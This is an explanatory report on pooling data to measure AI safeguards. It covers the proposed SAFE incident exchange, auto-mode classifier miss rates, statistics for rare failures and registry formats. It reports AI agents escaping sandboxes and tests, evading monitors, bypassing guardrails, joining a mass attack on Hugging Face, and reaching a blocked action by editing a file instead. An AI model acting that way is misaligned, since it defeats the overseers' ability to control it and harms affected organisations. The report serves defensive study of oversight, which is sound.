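On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published a draft industry plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance produced the draft, with work from its members Hugging Face, Nvidia, Cisco, Red Hat and CrowdStrike, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The alliance had formed a week earlier, after the Hugging Face break-in, and had more than 120 members.

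SAFE would accept confidential reports from developers, deployers, cloud providers, researchers and others. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would have to report. They include certain near misses, as well as cases where an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks authority to do so. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would still have to report an event if its agent had mistaken a real network for a simulation. As Axios describes it, the reporting requirement depends on what the agent did, not on who prompted it, so an agent that broke into a supplier's system because of a prompt injection would seem to qualify, although the federal definition would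 exclude it.

Members would work to these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours |
| Send a first confidential report to SAFE | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

They would also keep the prompts, the record of the agent's actions, and details of its permissions and credentials. SAFE's reviewers would then examine everything around the agent, including its safeguards, monitoring and operators, and look for failures that recur among members. This is more than any of the laws require, and could show, for instance, that agents in several companies had escaped through the same badly configured gateway.

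Descriptions of the draft mention incidents and near misses, but not sessions in which nothing went wrong. Some members could supply figures for those sessions. Uber has given the alliance a tool that reconstructs what an agent did and why, and SiliconANGLE reports that the company runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. As a hypothetical example, if Uber reported two incidents in a 30-day month, SAFE could compare them with roughly six million sessions. This denominator would be crude, because most sessions may never have tested a safeguard, but Uber could supply it with little effort.

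A more awkward problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance, as Cybersecurity Dive points out, and Google had not joined by 4 August. SAFE grew out of incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests, yet neither company would have to tell it about the next one. SAFE might still hear from a victim, as Hugging Face was, or from a financial company that uses the model, since Capital One and Visa are members, but neither the victim nor the user could see what happened inside the developer's test environment.

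The three absent companies want to create a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If that body started a separate reporting scheme, AI reporting could end up like Europe's device registries, with several collections of data that nobody can combine.

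SAFE may not start soon. In September 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments. The draft gives members no formal legal protection when they disclose something damaging. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia helped write the draft, and companies may object once they have an incident to report.

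### No scheme counts the exposures

There are also smaller reporting channels. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended) and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of a system for outside researchers to report flaws such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). A jailbreak report identifies a weak safeguard before anyone is harmed, but it cannot show how many people are trying the same prompt.

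Public databases collect incident reports from sources outside the companies. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone about alleged harm and near harm, while a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gathers cases from the news. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. This is good for coverage but makes trends hard to interpret, because volunteers could send in twice as many cases next year even if AI systems fail no more often.

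| Scheme | Who reports | What triggers a report | Are exposures counted? | Are safeguards recorded? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force); New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | No | Not part of the definition | State authorities; no assured independent investigation |
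| EU AI Act | Developers | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | No | Possibly, in the account of what went wrong | The AI Office can investigate powerful general-purpose models |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents | An agent's significant uninstructed actions against controls; near misses | No | In evidence that each organisation keeps | Outside auditors, if the organisation uses them |
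| SAFE (proposed) | Members of the exchange | Unauthorised access, breached confidences, continued probing, some near misses | Not in the published outline | Yes, in reviews of incidents | The exchange's reviewers |
| Public incident databases | Anyone, or the press | Harm, and in some databases near harm | No | If the submission or news story mentions them | The database's editors |

Data on which safeguards were in place during incidents can mislead unless a registry also counts how often AI systems run with and without them. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that incident reports might reveal whether models that lack certain safeguards are disproportionately involved in harm. In an invented example, 30 of 100 reported incidents involve agents that work without human approval. If 30% of all agent tasks run without approval, tasks with and without it fail equally often. If only 3% do, those tasks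 fail about 14 times as often as the rest. If 60% do, they fail less than a third as often, perhaps because companies require approval only for dangerous work.

The legal duties in the table fall on developers, and the federal practices mainly concern training and evaluation. Most of these schemes also barely cover the bank that sets an agent's permissions and employs the clerk who approves the agent's refunds, although the bank may be the only organisation that can report how the clerk performs.

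### A registry of radiology algorithms

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, a registry that collects data from the use of medical algorithms rather than from reports of failure. It follows algorithms that help radiologists read scans, for example by marking a possible bleed in the brain. According to ACR's *About Assess-AI*, radiologists report how well the algorithm worked at the time they used it. The registry adds details of the examination, such as the scanner's maker, magnet strength or number of detectors, and relevant patient demographics.

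Hospitals therefore send data without waiting for an accident. Because the registry includes examinations in which the algorithm worked as well as those in which it failed, it can in principle be used to calculate how often the algorithm fails. Details about the scanner and the patient help explain that rate. Suppose an algorithm agrees with radiologists on 95% of scans from one manufacturer's machines and 80% of scans from another's. A hospital that owns only the second kind might conclude that the algorithm is poor, while a hospital with only the first kind would see nothing wrong. Pooled data could show both hospitals that the algorithm's performance depends on the scanner. A content filter's performance might also vary between languages, or between a school's users and a bank's.

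In return, according to ACR's *Assess-AI*, healthcare leaders get continuous monitoring data they can use to reduce risk and improve performance. As the surgical registries showed, such data help patients only if someone at the hospital acts on them.

In radiology, the algorithm's answer can also be compared with a radiologist's, because a radiologist normally reads each scan anyway. AI companies would struggle to copy this check, since nobody reads every request that a chatbot's filter lets through. The check is imperfect, because a radiologist who has already seen the algorithm's answer may be inclined to agree with it, which would make the algorithm look better than it is.

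Hospitals could instead report AI safety events to an outside body without naming the hospital or the patient. They might be more candid, and a single good description of an error can warn everyone else about a fault. But if the outside body does not know where reports came from, it cannot calculate an error rate per scan or notice that five reports concern the same badly installed algorithm. The surgical registry NSQIP avoids this problem by hiding hospitals' identities from one another but not from the college that runs it. SAFE's plan for confidential reports could work similarly if the exchange knows who sent them.

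### An accurate algorithm and an effective safeguard

Assess-AI measures how well an algorithm's answers match the correct ones. This does not show a safeguard's effect, which is the difference between what happened with the safeguard and what would have happened without it.

A more accurate algorithm can be a worse safeguard, as an invented example shows. Among 1,000 patients who have a brain scan, 50 have a bleed. Radiologists working alone find 46 of the bleeds. Algorithm A finds 45 of the 50, or 90%, but the radiologists would have found 44 of those anyway. Algorithm B finds only 35, or 70%, but these include all four that the radiologists would have missed. If the radiologists act on every correct alert and otherwise work as before, they find 47 bleeds with A and 50 with B.

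The same thing can happen when AI companies stack safeguards. A filter that catches 90% of harmful requests adds little if the model behind it would have refused nearly all of them. A filter that catches fewer could add more if it stops those the model would have answered, so a registry that ranked filters by catch rate might rank the less useful one higher.

Safeguards also change how people behave. Radiologists who trust algorithm A may look less carefully at the scans it leaves unmarked. If they then missed two bleeds they would otherwise have found, the hospital would find 45 in total, one fewer than with no algorithm, even though the algorithm's accuracy would still be 90%. A clerk who knows that a monitor is watching the AI agent could similarly become less careful.

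Blocked actions are also harder to assess than medical scans. A second radiologist can reread an archived scan to check whether an algorithm marked it correctly, but when a safeguard blocks an agent's action, often nobody can tell whether the action would have caused harm. A large number of blocks is not evidence that the safeguard works, because each block might have prevented serious harm or only inconvenienced a customer.

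*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that comes closer to recording a safeguard at work. It is for AI agents that arrange care, such as by finding a nursing home for a patient who is ready to leave hospital. The agent may only propose an action. Separate software checks the proposal against the patient's data and the hospital's current rules, then approves it, sends it back for revision, vetoes it or passes it to a member of staff. The system logs every verdict, with the evidence and the version of the rules behind it, in a form that makes later changes detectable. It is also meant to track how often staff override the software and how often the software escalates a case needlessly.

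Such a log would contain information that the incident schemes lack. Each proposal counts as an exposure, whether the software approved or stopped it, and the recorded versions distinguish an old safeguard from its replacement. The needless escalations give some idea of how much the safeguard burdens its users. Wu and colleagues illustrate why that matters with an earlier system that monitored messages between AI agents. It intercepted all 162 attacks that its testers staged, but they did not try it on harmless messages, so nobody knows how many of those it would also have stopped.

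ClinGuard is still a proof of concept. The researchers ran it on past hospital records and have proposed a pilot at Duke University, but they do not claim that it improves safety. Its log would need an outside check before a registry could use it, because if the software wrongly approved a harmful proposal, the log would show only an approval.

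## Choosing safeguards and outcomes that can be counted

Before deployers can pool results, they need a question they can answer with data. "Does the safeguard work?" is too vague. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether the agent's riskier actions may go ahead without the user's approval. Published estimates of the share of dangerous actions or attacks that get past auto mode range from 0% to 81%.

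### Making the question specific

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a miss rate of 17% on 52 dangerous actions that the agent attempted in employees' real sessions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a miss rate of 81%. They gave the agent 128 requests with unclear limits, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a system where other people's jobs had similar names. The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 115 went through. Ji and colleagues stress that the two rates are not comparable, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

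A measurable question specifies the safeguard and its version, the population, the comparison, the outcome and the period. The version matters because safeguards change quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testing company Apollo Research found attacks that got past the classifier. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

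Defining the population includes choosing which actions to count. Auto mode lets the agent edit files in its project folder without consulting the classifier. Leaving those edits out of Ji and colleagues' count lowers the miss rate from 81% to 70%. A user who wants to know how well auto mode protects them needs the 81% figure, while an engineer trying to improve the classifier needs the 70% figure.

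The right comparison depends on what the user would otherwise do. Anthropic acknowledges that a 17% miss rate is a large improvement for someone who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for someone who reads every command carefully.

A complete question might be: "When coding agents working for paying customers attempted actions beyond the user's instructions in June, what share of those actions did version 2 of the classifier let through, compared with version 1 run on the same actions?" Two deployers who answer this question will at least be measuring the same thing if they agree on what counts as "beyond the user's instructions".

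### Measures for each kind of safeguard

The table suggests a starting point for the four main kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Exposure | Failure | False block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | One request and its reply | A harmful exchange that the filter let through | A harmless exchange that it refused | Extra computing and delay per exchange |
| Agent monitor | One agent task | A task with a harmful action and no alarm in time to stop it | A legitimate task that an alarm stopped or held up | Computing per task; staff time per alarm |
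| Permission limit | One action that the agent attempts | An action beyond the agent's authority that went ahead | An authorised action that the limit stopped | Time to configure it; tasks the agent could not finish |
| Human approval | One request for approval | A harmful action that the person approved | A legitimate action that the person refused | The person's time; the agent's waiting time |

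Failures and false blocks need different denominators. A miss rate divides failures by the exposures the safeguard should have stopped, and a false-block rate divides false blocks by the legitimate exposures. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, which means about 40 were wrongly blocked. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Companies have plenty of legitimate actions to study but very few confirmed dangerous ones, which is a good reason to pool the dangerous ones.

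A false-block rate depends on which queries are counted. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a content filter on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The filter flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The paper defines this figure as a share of all queries, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are almost the same if nearly every refusal is a mistake. If, hypothetically, three in five refusals were correct, the false-block rate would be about 0.02%.

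The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original filter's rate of 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues give a rate of 0.073% for the previous-generation system they tested, which would make the drop about 32%.

The record should include each safeguard's delay and expense, because a company may reject a good safeguard that is too slow or expensive. Anthropic reports that the original filter added 23.7% to computing costs and its successor added roughly 1%. OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model outside the company, and *Exstill* (2026) reports that this has a significant computing cost. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports a median delay of 3.2 seconds and a cost of about two cents per task for an automated approver that first tries out a coding agent's commands in a sandbox.

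For human approval, the share of requests approved is easy to log but is a poor measure of failures. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and most of those prompts are probably safe. To measure failures, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers caught 143 (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). People caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

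Planted commands give an exact denominator, as tests before release do. But these testers worked on someone else's code and had nothing to lose, and engineers protecting their own company's database might be more careful. Deployers could run the same test on their own staff and report the results, which would also show how much approval fatigue varies between workplaces.

### When a block does not mean harm avoided

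A blocked action is an intermediate outcome, and the harm the block was meant to prevent is the final outcome. Intermediate outcomes are more common and can be observed sooner, so a registry will have to rely on them heavily. But they are misleading when the same harm can happen another way.

In an example from Ji and colleagues, the classifier blocks an agent's command to cancel someone else's job, but the agent can delete the same job by editing a file, which the classifier never checks. A log of only the classifier's decisions would show a success. In their tests, auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 unauthorised actions, but the share of tasks the agent completed safely rose only from 29.7% to 32.8%, or four more tasks out of 128. The classifier also blocked some legitimate actions.

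Approvals can also be misleading evidence of whether a safeguard works. *Shall We Approve?* describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had asked for. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote the project's source code. The other updated a database but deleted three of its tables. If the registry defined a failure as an action outside the user's instructions, it would record neither command as a failure.

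Final outcomes are harder to observe, especially when the harm happens outside the deployer's systems. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are.

Harm from coding agents is easier to track because much of it appears in the session itself. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

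That is a 2.6-fold difference in a final outcome. In the experiment with planted commands, people missed almost eight times as many as the classifier did. The two results come from different populations, so the gap between them has no single explanation, but it is a reason not to assume that a safeguard that misses an eighth as many dangerous commands will cut harm to an eighth. The session figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they would mislead if the safety systems were more likely to flag one mode's harmless sessions than the other's.

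The reliability of an intermediate outcome therefore depends on what can happen after the block. If a permission limit stops an agent from deleting a database and the agent has no other access to it, the database is safe from that agent. But if a filter refuses a question about making a weapon, the user can still seek an answer by rephrasing it, opening another account or trying another company's model.

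### What a risk argument needs

A developer may need to argue that the risk from people misusing its model is acceptably low, and a miss rate is not enough for that. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns novices who might use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm, and it depends on how much extra time the safeguards add to their attempts.

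To estimate that time, the developer gives a set of harmful requests to a red team, people whose job is to get past the safeguards. The developer records how long each member takes to get one request answered, two answered, and so on, then adds the time a real attacker would lose to account bans. The result is E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unguarded assistant and r/Q + E(r) days with a guarded one. The model assumes that the novice's chance of success is the same after either period.

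The expected harm per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of effort, and f(t) describes how long different people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards reduce the harm because some people give up before they succeed. The developer also subtracts the harm that novices would cause without the assistant, so that the answer covers only what the assistant adds.

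Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people make an attempt each year and a success causes $1 billion of damage. With an unguarded assistant, anyone who keeps going for 20 days has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who stops sooner has none. Eight of the ten would last that long, so the expected damage is $800 million a year. If safeguards raise the time needed to 60 days, and only two people would last that long, the expected damage falls to $200 million. If the same people would cause $50 million of expected damage without any assistant, the guarded assistant adds $150 million of expected damage a year.

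Those 40 days cannot be calculated from a filter's miss rate. A filter that misses 1% of harmful requests might delay an attacker for weeks if the attacker has to get lucky each time, or for an afternoon if one trick works on every later request. Cunningham and colleagues compared two filter designs. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in both at almost the same rate, about 0.009 per 1,000 attempts, but finding one took less time on average with the second design. The comparison rests on only two weaknesses in one design and five in the other, but it shows that filters can be similar in the number of attempts needed to find a weakness and still differ in the time needed.

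A registry could supply some of the data this argument needs. Deployers cannot see how many hours an attacker spent preparing, but they can record how many blocked requests an account made before one got through, and how long a known jailbreak kept working. The duration matters because the developer described by Clymer and colleagues allows itself a month to respond when a new jailbreak defeats its safeguards. In their example simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit.

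The registry could not provide data on how much damage each success causes or how willing people are to keep trying, so experts would have to estimate both. Clymer and colleagues describe their own model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that this kind of argument is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

### What no failures can prove

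Suppose a deployer records 50,000 exposures and no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. For this deployer, the bound is about 6 failures per 100,000 exposures. If twelve such deployers share the same failure rate and pool their records, they have 600,000 exposures with no failures, and the bound falls to about 0.5 per 100,000.

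*Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and drug-safety researchers use it routinely. For example, researchers studying the painkiller methoxyflurane planned to follow 1,250 patients. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* explains that if none had liver problems, the true rate would very probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance recommends the rule for side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale, and advises against calculating their frequency from voluntary reports. The same caution applies to voluntary reports of AI incidents.

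The rule works only if someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

The assumption of a shared rate is just as important. Suppose 11 of the 12 deployers have perfect safeguards and the twelfth has a true rate of 6 per 100,000. The average is 0.5 per 100,000, and there is still about a 5% chance that none of them records a failure. The pooled bound therefore applies only to the average deployer. Customers of a particular deployer cannot rely on it, because that deployer's own data still exclude only rates above 6 per 100,000.

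Exposures also have to be independent. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 prompt-injection attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. But the 720 attacks were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If every repeat of a scenario would have the same result, there are only 72 independent results, and the bound is about 4%. The right figure is probably between the two.

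The zero also doesn't show that auto mode made the difference. In the same test, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. At that rate, 720 independent attacks on a model without auto mode would have about an even chance of all failing.

### How many exposures a comparison needs

Comparing two safeguards takes far more data than putting a limit on one. Suppose a new filter is meant to cut failures from 20 to 10 per 100,000 exposures. A study with 80% power would detect a real improvement of that size four times out of five. Using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of exposures needed in each group is approximately

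n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. This comes to about 235,000 exposures with the old filter and as many with the new one. Smaller improvements need much more: detecting a fall from 20 to 18 per 100,000 would take about 7.5 million in each group.

In the first example, the old filter would fail about 47 times and the new one about 24 times. Those counts stay the same for any rare failure whose rate halves, so a deployer can estimate a study's length from how long the old safeguard would take to fail 47 times.

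The calculation again assumes independent exposures, but exposures from one deployer tend to resemble each other because they share users, settings and attackers. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups, which here are deployers. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of exposures from each deployer and ρ is the correlation. With 50,000 exposures per deployer and a correlation of 0.0001, the factor is about six. Each filter would then need about 1.4 million exposures, from 29 deployers.

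Even a correlation of 0.0001 matters when failures are rare. If the average rate is 20 failures per 100,000, that correlation implies that deployers' true rates have a standard deviation of about 14 per 100,000, so some deployers would have failure rates several times higher than others. These differences might be smaller or larger in practice, since nobody has published the correlation for AI safeguards.

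Collecting more data from the same companies would barely help. At this correlation, one deployer's exposures can never provide more information than 10,000 independent ones, however many it submits. Its first 50,000 are equivalent to about 8,300 independent exposures, and another 50,000 add only about 800. A registry comparing two filters across companies would therefore gain more from a new member than from much more data from an existing one. Testing both filters within each company would avoid much of this loss of information, because the company's peculiarities would affect both.

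### Which outcomes happen often enough

Minor failures of control seem to be common. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September article for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps, such as bypassing guardrails, escaping from sandboxes and trying to evade monitors.

That count is not a failure rate, because it mixes internal tests with real use and successful attempts with unsuccessful ones. Most incidents are not known to have caused harm, and some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour. Dividing the incidents by the number of test runs companies conduct, which Mills' sources put at hundreds of thousands or more, would not give a failure rate either, because some incidents happened outside tests. Many incidents may also be connected, as when about 700 agents joined the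 attack on Hugging Face.

Still, judging by this count, a registry would probably have enough events. If only 1% of 20,000 incidents were separate failures of comparable safeguards with known exposures, there would be 200. That is well above the roughly 71 needed to detect a halving, though that figure makes no allowance for clustering.

The next table shows how many exposures each group would need for a study to detect a halving of various rates, again without clustering. The first rate, which Mills reported, is from Anthropic's tests of its Opus 5.5 model on tasks that the model could not complete without leaving its sandbox.

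| Outcome | Starting rate | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to escape a sandbox in an adversarial test | 1.5% of runs | 3,100 runs |
| Serious unrequested harm with auto mode | 2.4% of flagged sessions | 1,900 flagged sessions |
| False block by auto mode | 0.4% of legitimate actions | 12,000 legitimate actions |
| Refusal by Anthropic's content filter | 0.05% of queries | 94,000 queries |
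| Failure of the invented filter | 20 per 100,000 exposures | 235,000 exposures |
| Unauthorised access to another organisation's systems | 4 in 481 million transcripts | 5.7 billion transcripts |

A large deployer could study false blocks and refusals on its own, so missed dangerous actions are a better reason to pool data. Detecting a halving of auto mode's 17% miss rate would take about 240 confirmed dangerous actions for each version, and Anthropic had 52. Five companies with 52 each could together test one version. Serious harm to files and databases also looks frequent enough to count, at least among sessions that a safety system has already flagged, so the registry could check its intermediate outcomes against this final one.

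Unauthorised access of the kind Anthropic found is too rare for such comparisons, and catastrophes are rarer still. Three years without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above one a year. If one happened every ten years on average, observing 47 would take 470 years.

For catastrophic risks, a registry can therefore count only possible precursors, such as sandbox escapes and successful jailbreaks. Connecting these to the final harm requires a separate argument, like that of Clymer and colleagues, and the registry's data could not confirm the connection. For example, if a new filter stopped thousands of clumsy attempts but none of the skilled ones, recorded failures would fall sharply while the risk of catastrophe would hardly change.

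## Designing the shared record

Deployers that agree on what to count still need a common form for recording it. The form has to cover millions of uneventful exposures without requiring too much paperwork, and include enough detail about each failure to explain it. A record with two layers could do both. Every deployer would regularly report counts of all its exposures, and fill in a detailed record only for each failure and a random sample of ordinary exposures.

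### Counts for everything, details for a few

Suppose a bank's AI agent reads customers' messages and proposes refunds, which a clerk approves or refuses. A filter checks each message for hidden instructions before the agent sees it. In this invented example, 120,000 messages arrived in June. The filter passed 119,000, blocked 940 and timed out on the other 60. The bank later learned that 12 of the messages the filter had passed were harmful.

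These numbers and the versions of the filter and the model form the bank's count for June. Software can take all of them from the logs except the 12 failures. The bank would split the count by task, type of user and the agent's permissions, and start a new count whenever it changed the filter or the model, so that the steward could calculate a failure rate for each.

The timeouts need their own line because they can change the result. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs AI models on medical images and logs a reason whenever a model does not run. At one hospital, 92 of 607 jobs failed, all because the scan lacked the kind of images the model needed. The failure rate is 15.2% if those jobs are counted and zero if they are excluded.

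The detailed record describes a single exposure. This one is for an invented failure at the same bank.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Definitions in use | Registry manual, version 2.1 |
| Reason for the record | Known failure |
| Model and version | Supplier's model, release of 3 June |
| Safeguard configuration and last change | Message filter 3.2, standard threshold, since 9 June; a clerk approves every refund |
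| Task class | Customer refund |
| User class | Retail customer, logged in |
| Agent's permissions | Can read orders and propose refunds; cannot pay them |
| What the safeguard did | Checked the message and passed it |
| What it should have done | Blocked it, because hidden text told the agent to refund an order that did not exist |
| Outcome | Filter failure; near miss, because the clerk refused the refund |
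| Severity | Actual loss: none. Potential loss: $400 |
| How and when someone detected it | The clerk noticed on 17 June, the same day |

Model and safeguard names should come from a list that the steward maintains. Ong, Kale and colleagues found in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* that the same medical device can have different product names in different countries, which makes it hard to trace across regulators' databases. The registry would have the same problem if three banks each typed in their own name for the same filter.

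The record includes the method of detection because a bank that starts auditing may record more failures without having a worse filter.

### Why ordinary exposures need records too

Suppose nine of the bank's 12 failures involved messages with attachments. The June count does not show how many messages had attachments, but the bank also filled in detailed records for one in every 400 ordinary exposures. Of those 300 records, 30 had attachments, which suggests that about 12,000 of the month's messages had them. The filter therefore failed about 75 times per 100,000 messages with attachments and about three times per 100,000 without.

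With a sample of 300, the true share of messages with attachments could easily be from 7% to 14%. Even at 14%, the filter would have failed about 18 times as often on those messages as on messages without attachments. The bank can learn this from 312 detailed records instead of 120,000.

The sample has to be random because the exposures people choose to examine are unusual. Doctors using PACS-AI rated only 638 of the AI's reports, or 14.9%, and 78.1% of those ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues warn that doctors look more often at cases the software has flagged or that they disagree with. If doctors had rated every report, the positive share could in principle have been anywhere from 12% to 97%. A random sample of 638 would have estimated that share to within about three percentage points.

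Software should pick the sample before anyone knows how each exposure turned out, so that a company cannot leave out awkward cases. A deployer could sample risky tasks more heavily, as long as each record includes its chance of selection. A record with a one in 400 chance of selection then stands for 400 exposures.

### What existing formats leave out

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) presents MedLog, a format designed for hospitals and the closest existing one to this detailed record. MedLog creates a record each time an AI model runs. Each record has nine fields: a header, the model, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, internal artifacts such as the model's reasoning, the outputs, the outcomes and users' feedback. Because the record begins when the model starts, it exists even if the model crashes, and staff can add the patient's outcome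 later. Identifiers can also link the steps of a longer task, so a registry could count an agent's 20 retries of a blocked action as 20 attempts within one task.

A trial in Bern, Switzerland, showed the value of logging uneventful exposures. The hospital's BEACON model warns intensive-care staff of organ failure. Among patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours, its average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last laboratory test became older. These patients were no safer, but BEACON scored them lower because a lack of recent tests usually means that doctors are not worried. Bedside staff could not see this failure because it consisted of missing alarms.

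MedLog has no field for safeguards. A filter that is an AI model can have its own linked record, but a permission limit or a clerk can't, because neither is a model. If a simple rule blocks a request before it reaches the model, there may be no record. MedLog also has no field for what a safeguard should have done.

The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose for incident reports handles uncertainty better. Reporters mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown, and can follow an initial report with later ones under the same number. The template requires the model's name and version. But safeguards appear only in an optional free-text box, along with the system's known limitations. The template has a field for when the incident was detected but none for how, so a reader may not be able to tell an audit finding from a customer's complaint.

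The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. According to *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the criteria include the system's task and level of autonomy, and companies can describe what they did to stop, prevent or reduce the risk. Such a description might mention a new filter without identifying the version that failed. Neither this framework nor Sidhu and colleagues' template covers exposures in which nothing went wrong.

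### Eight platforms, one form

A form with the right fields is still of little use if companies fill it in differently. The European Union has tested this on a very large scale. Under its Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must file a statement of reasons in a public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) lists the minimum contents, which include the action taken, the facts behind it, the legal grounds, and whether software detected the content or made the decision.

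In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) examined the 353 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. X labelled 99.8% of the content it moderated as synthetic media, a category that covers AI-generated content. Pinterest and LinkedIn labelled all of theirs as "other". Only three of the 16 large platforms that used the database filled in the optional field for the content's language, and none of those three was a social network.

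Platforms also publish summary reports on their moderation. In July 2025 the EU introduced common templates for these reports because inconsistent reporting had made platforms hard to compare, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). The EU also aligned the database's categories with the templates. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* states that people can now "easily compare" the volume of decisions across platforms.

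*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million statements from eight platforms in the second half of 2025 with the same platforms' summary reports to check this. The table gives some of the paper's totals for actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms, and its two columns should match.

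| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report | Report divided by database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 0.9 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 1.1 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 29 |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | about 180 |

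The data cannot show which column is right or why the two differ. Platforms may have made errors, counted differently or given the two tasks to separate teams.

Platforms also had to report their moderation software's recall, the share of violations it catches. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads, while Facebook reported 52% and X almost 99%. YouTube probably calculated its two figures differently, because the first would otherwise mean that its software misses nearly every violation in users' videos. Recall is one minus the miss rate, so a registry that published companies' own miss rates without checking the calculations could mislead readers just as badly.

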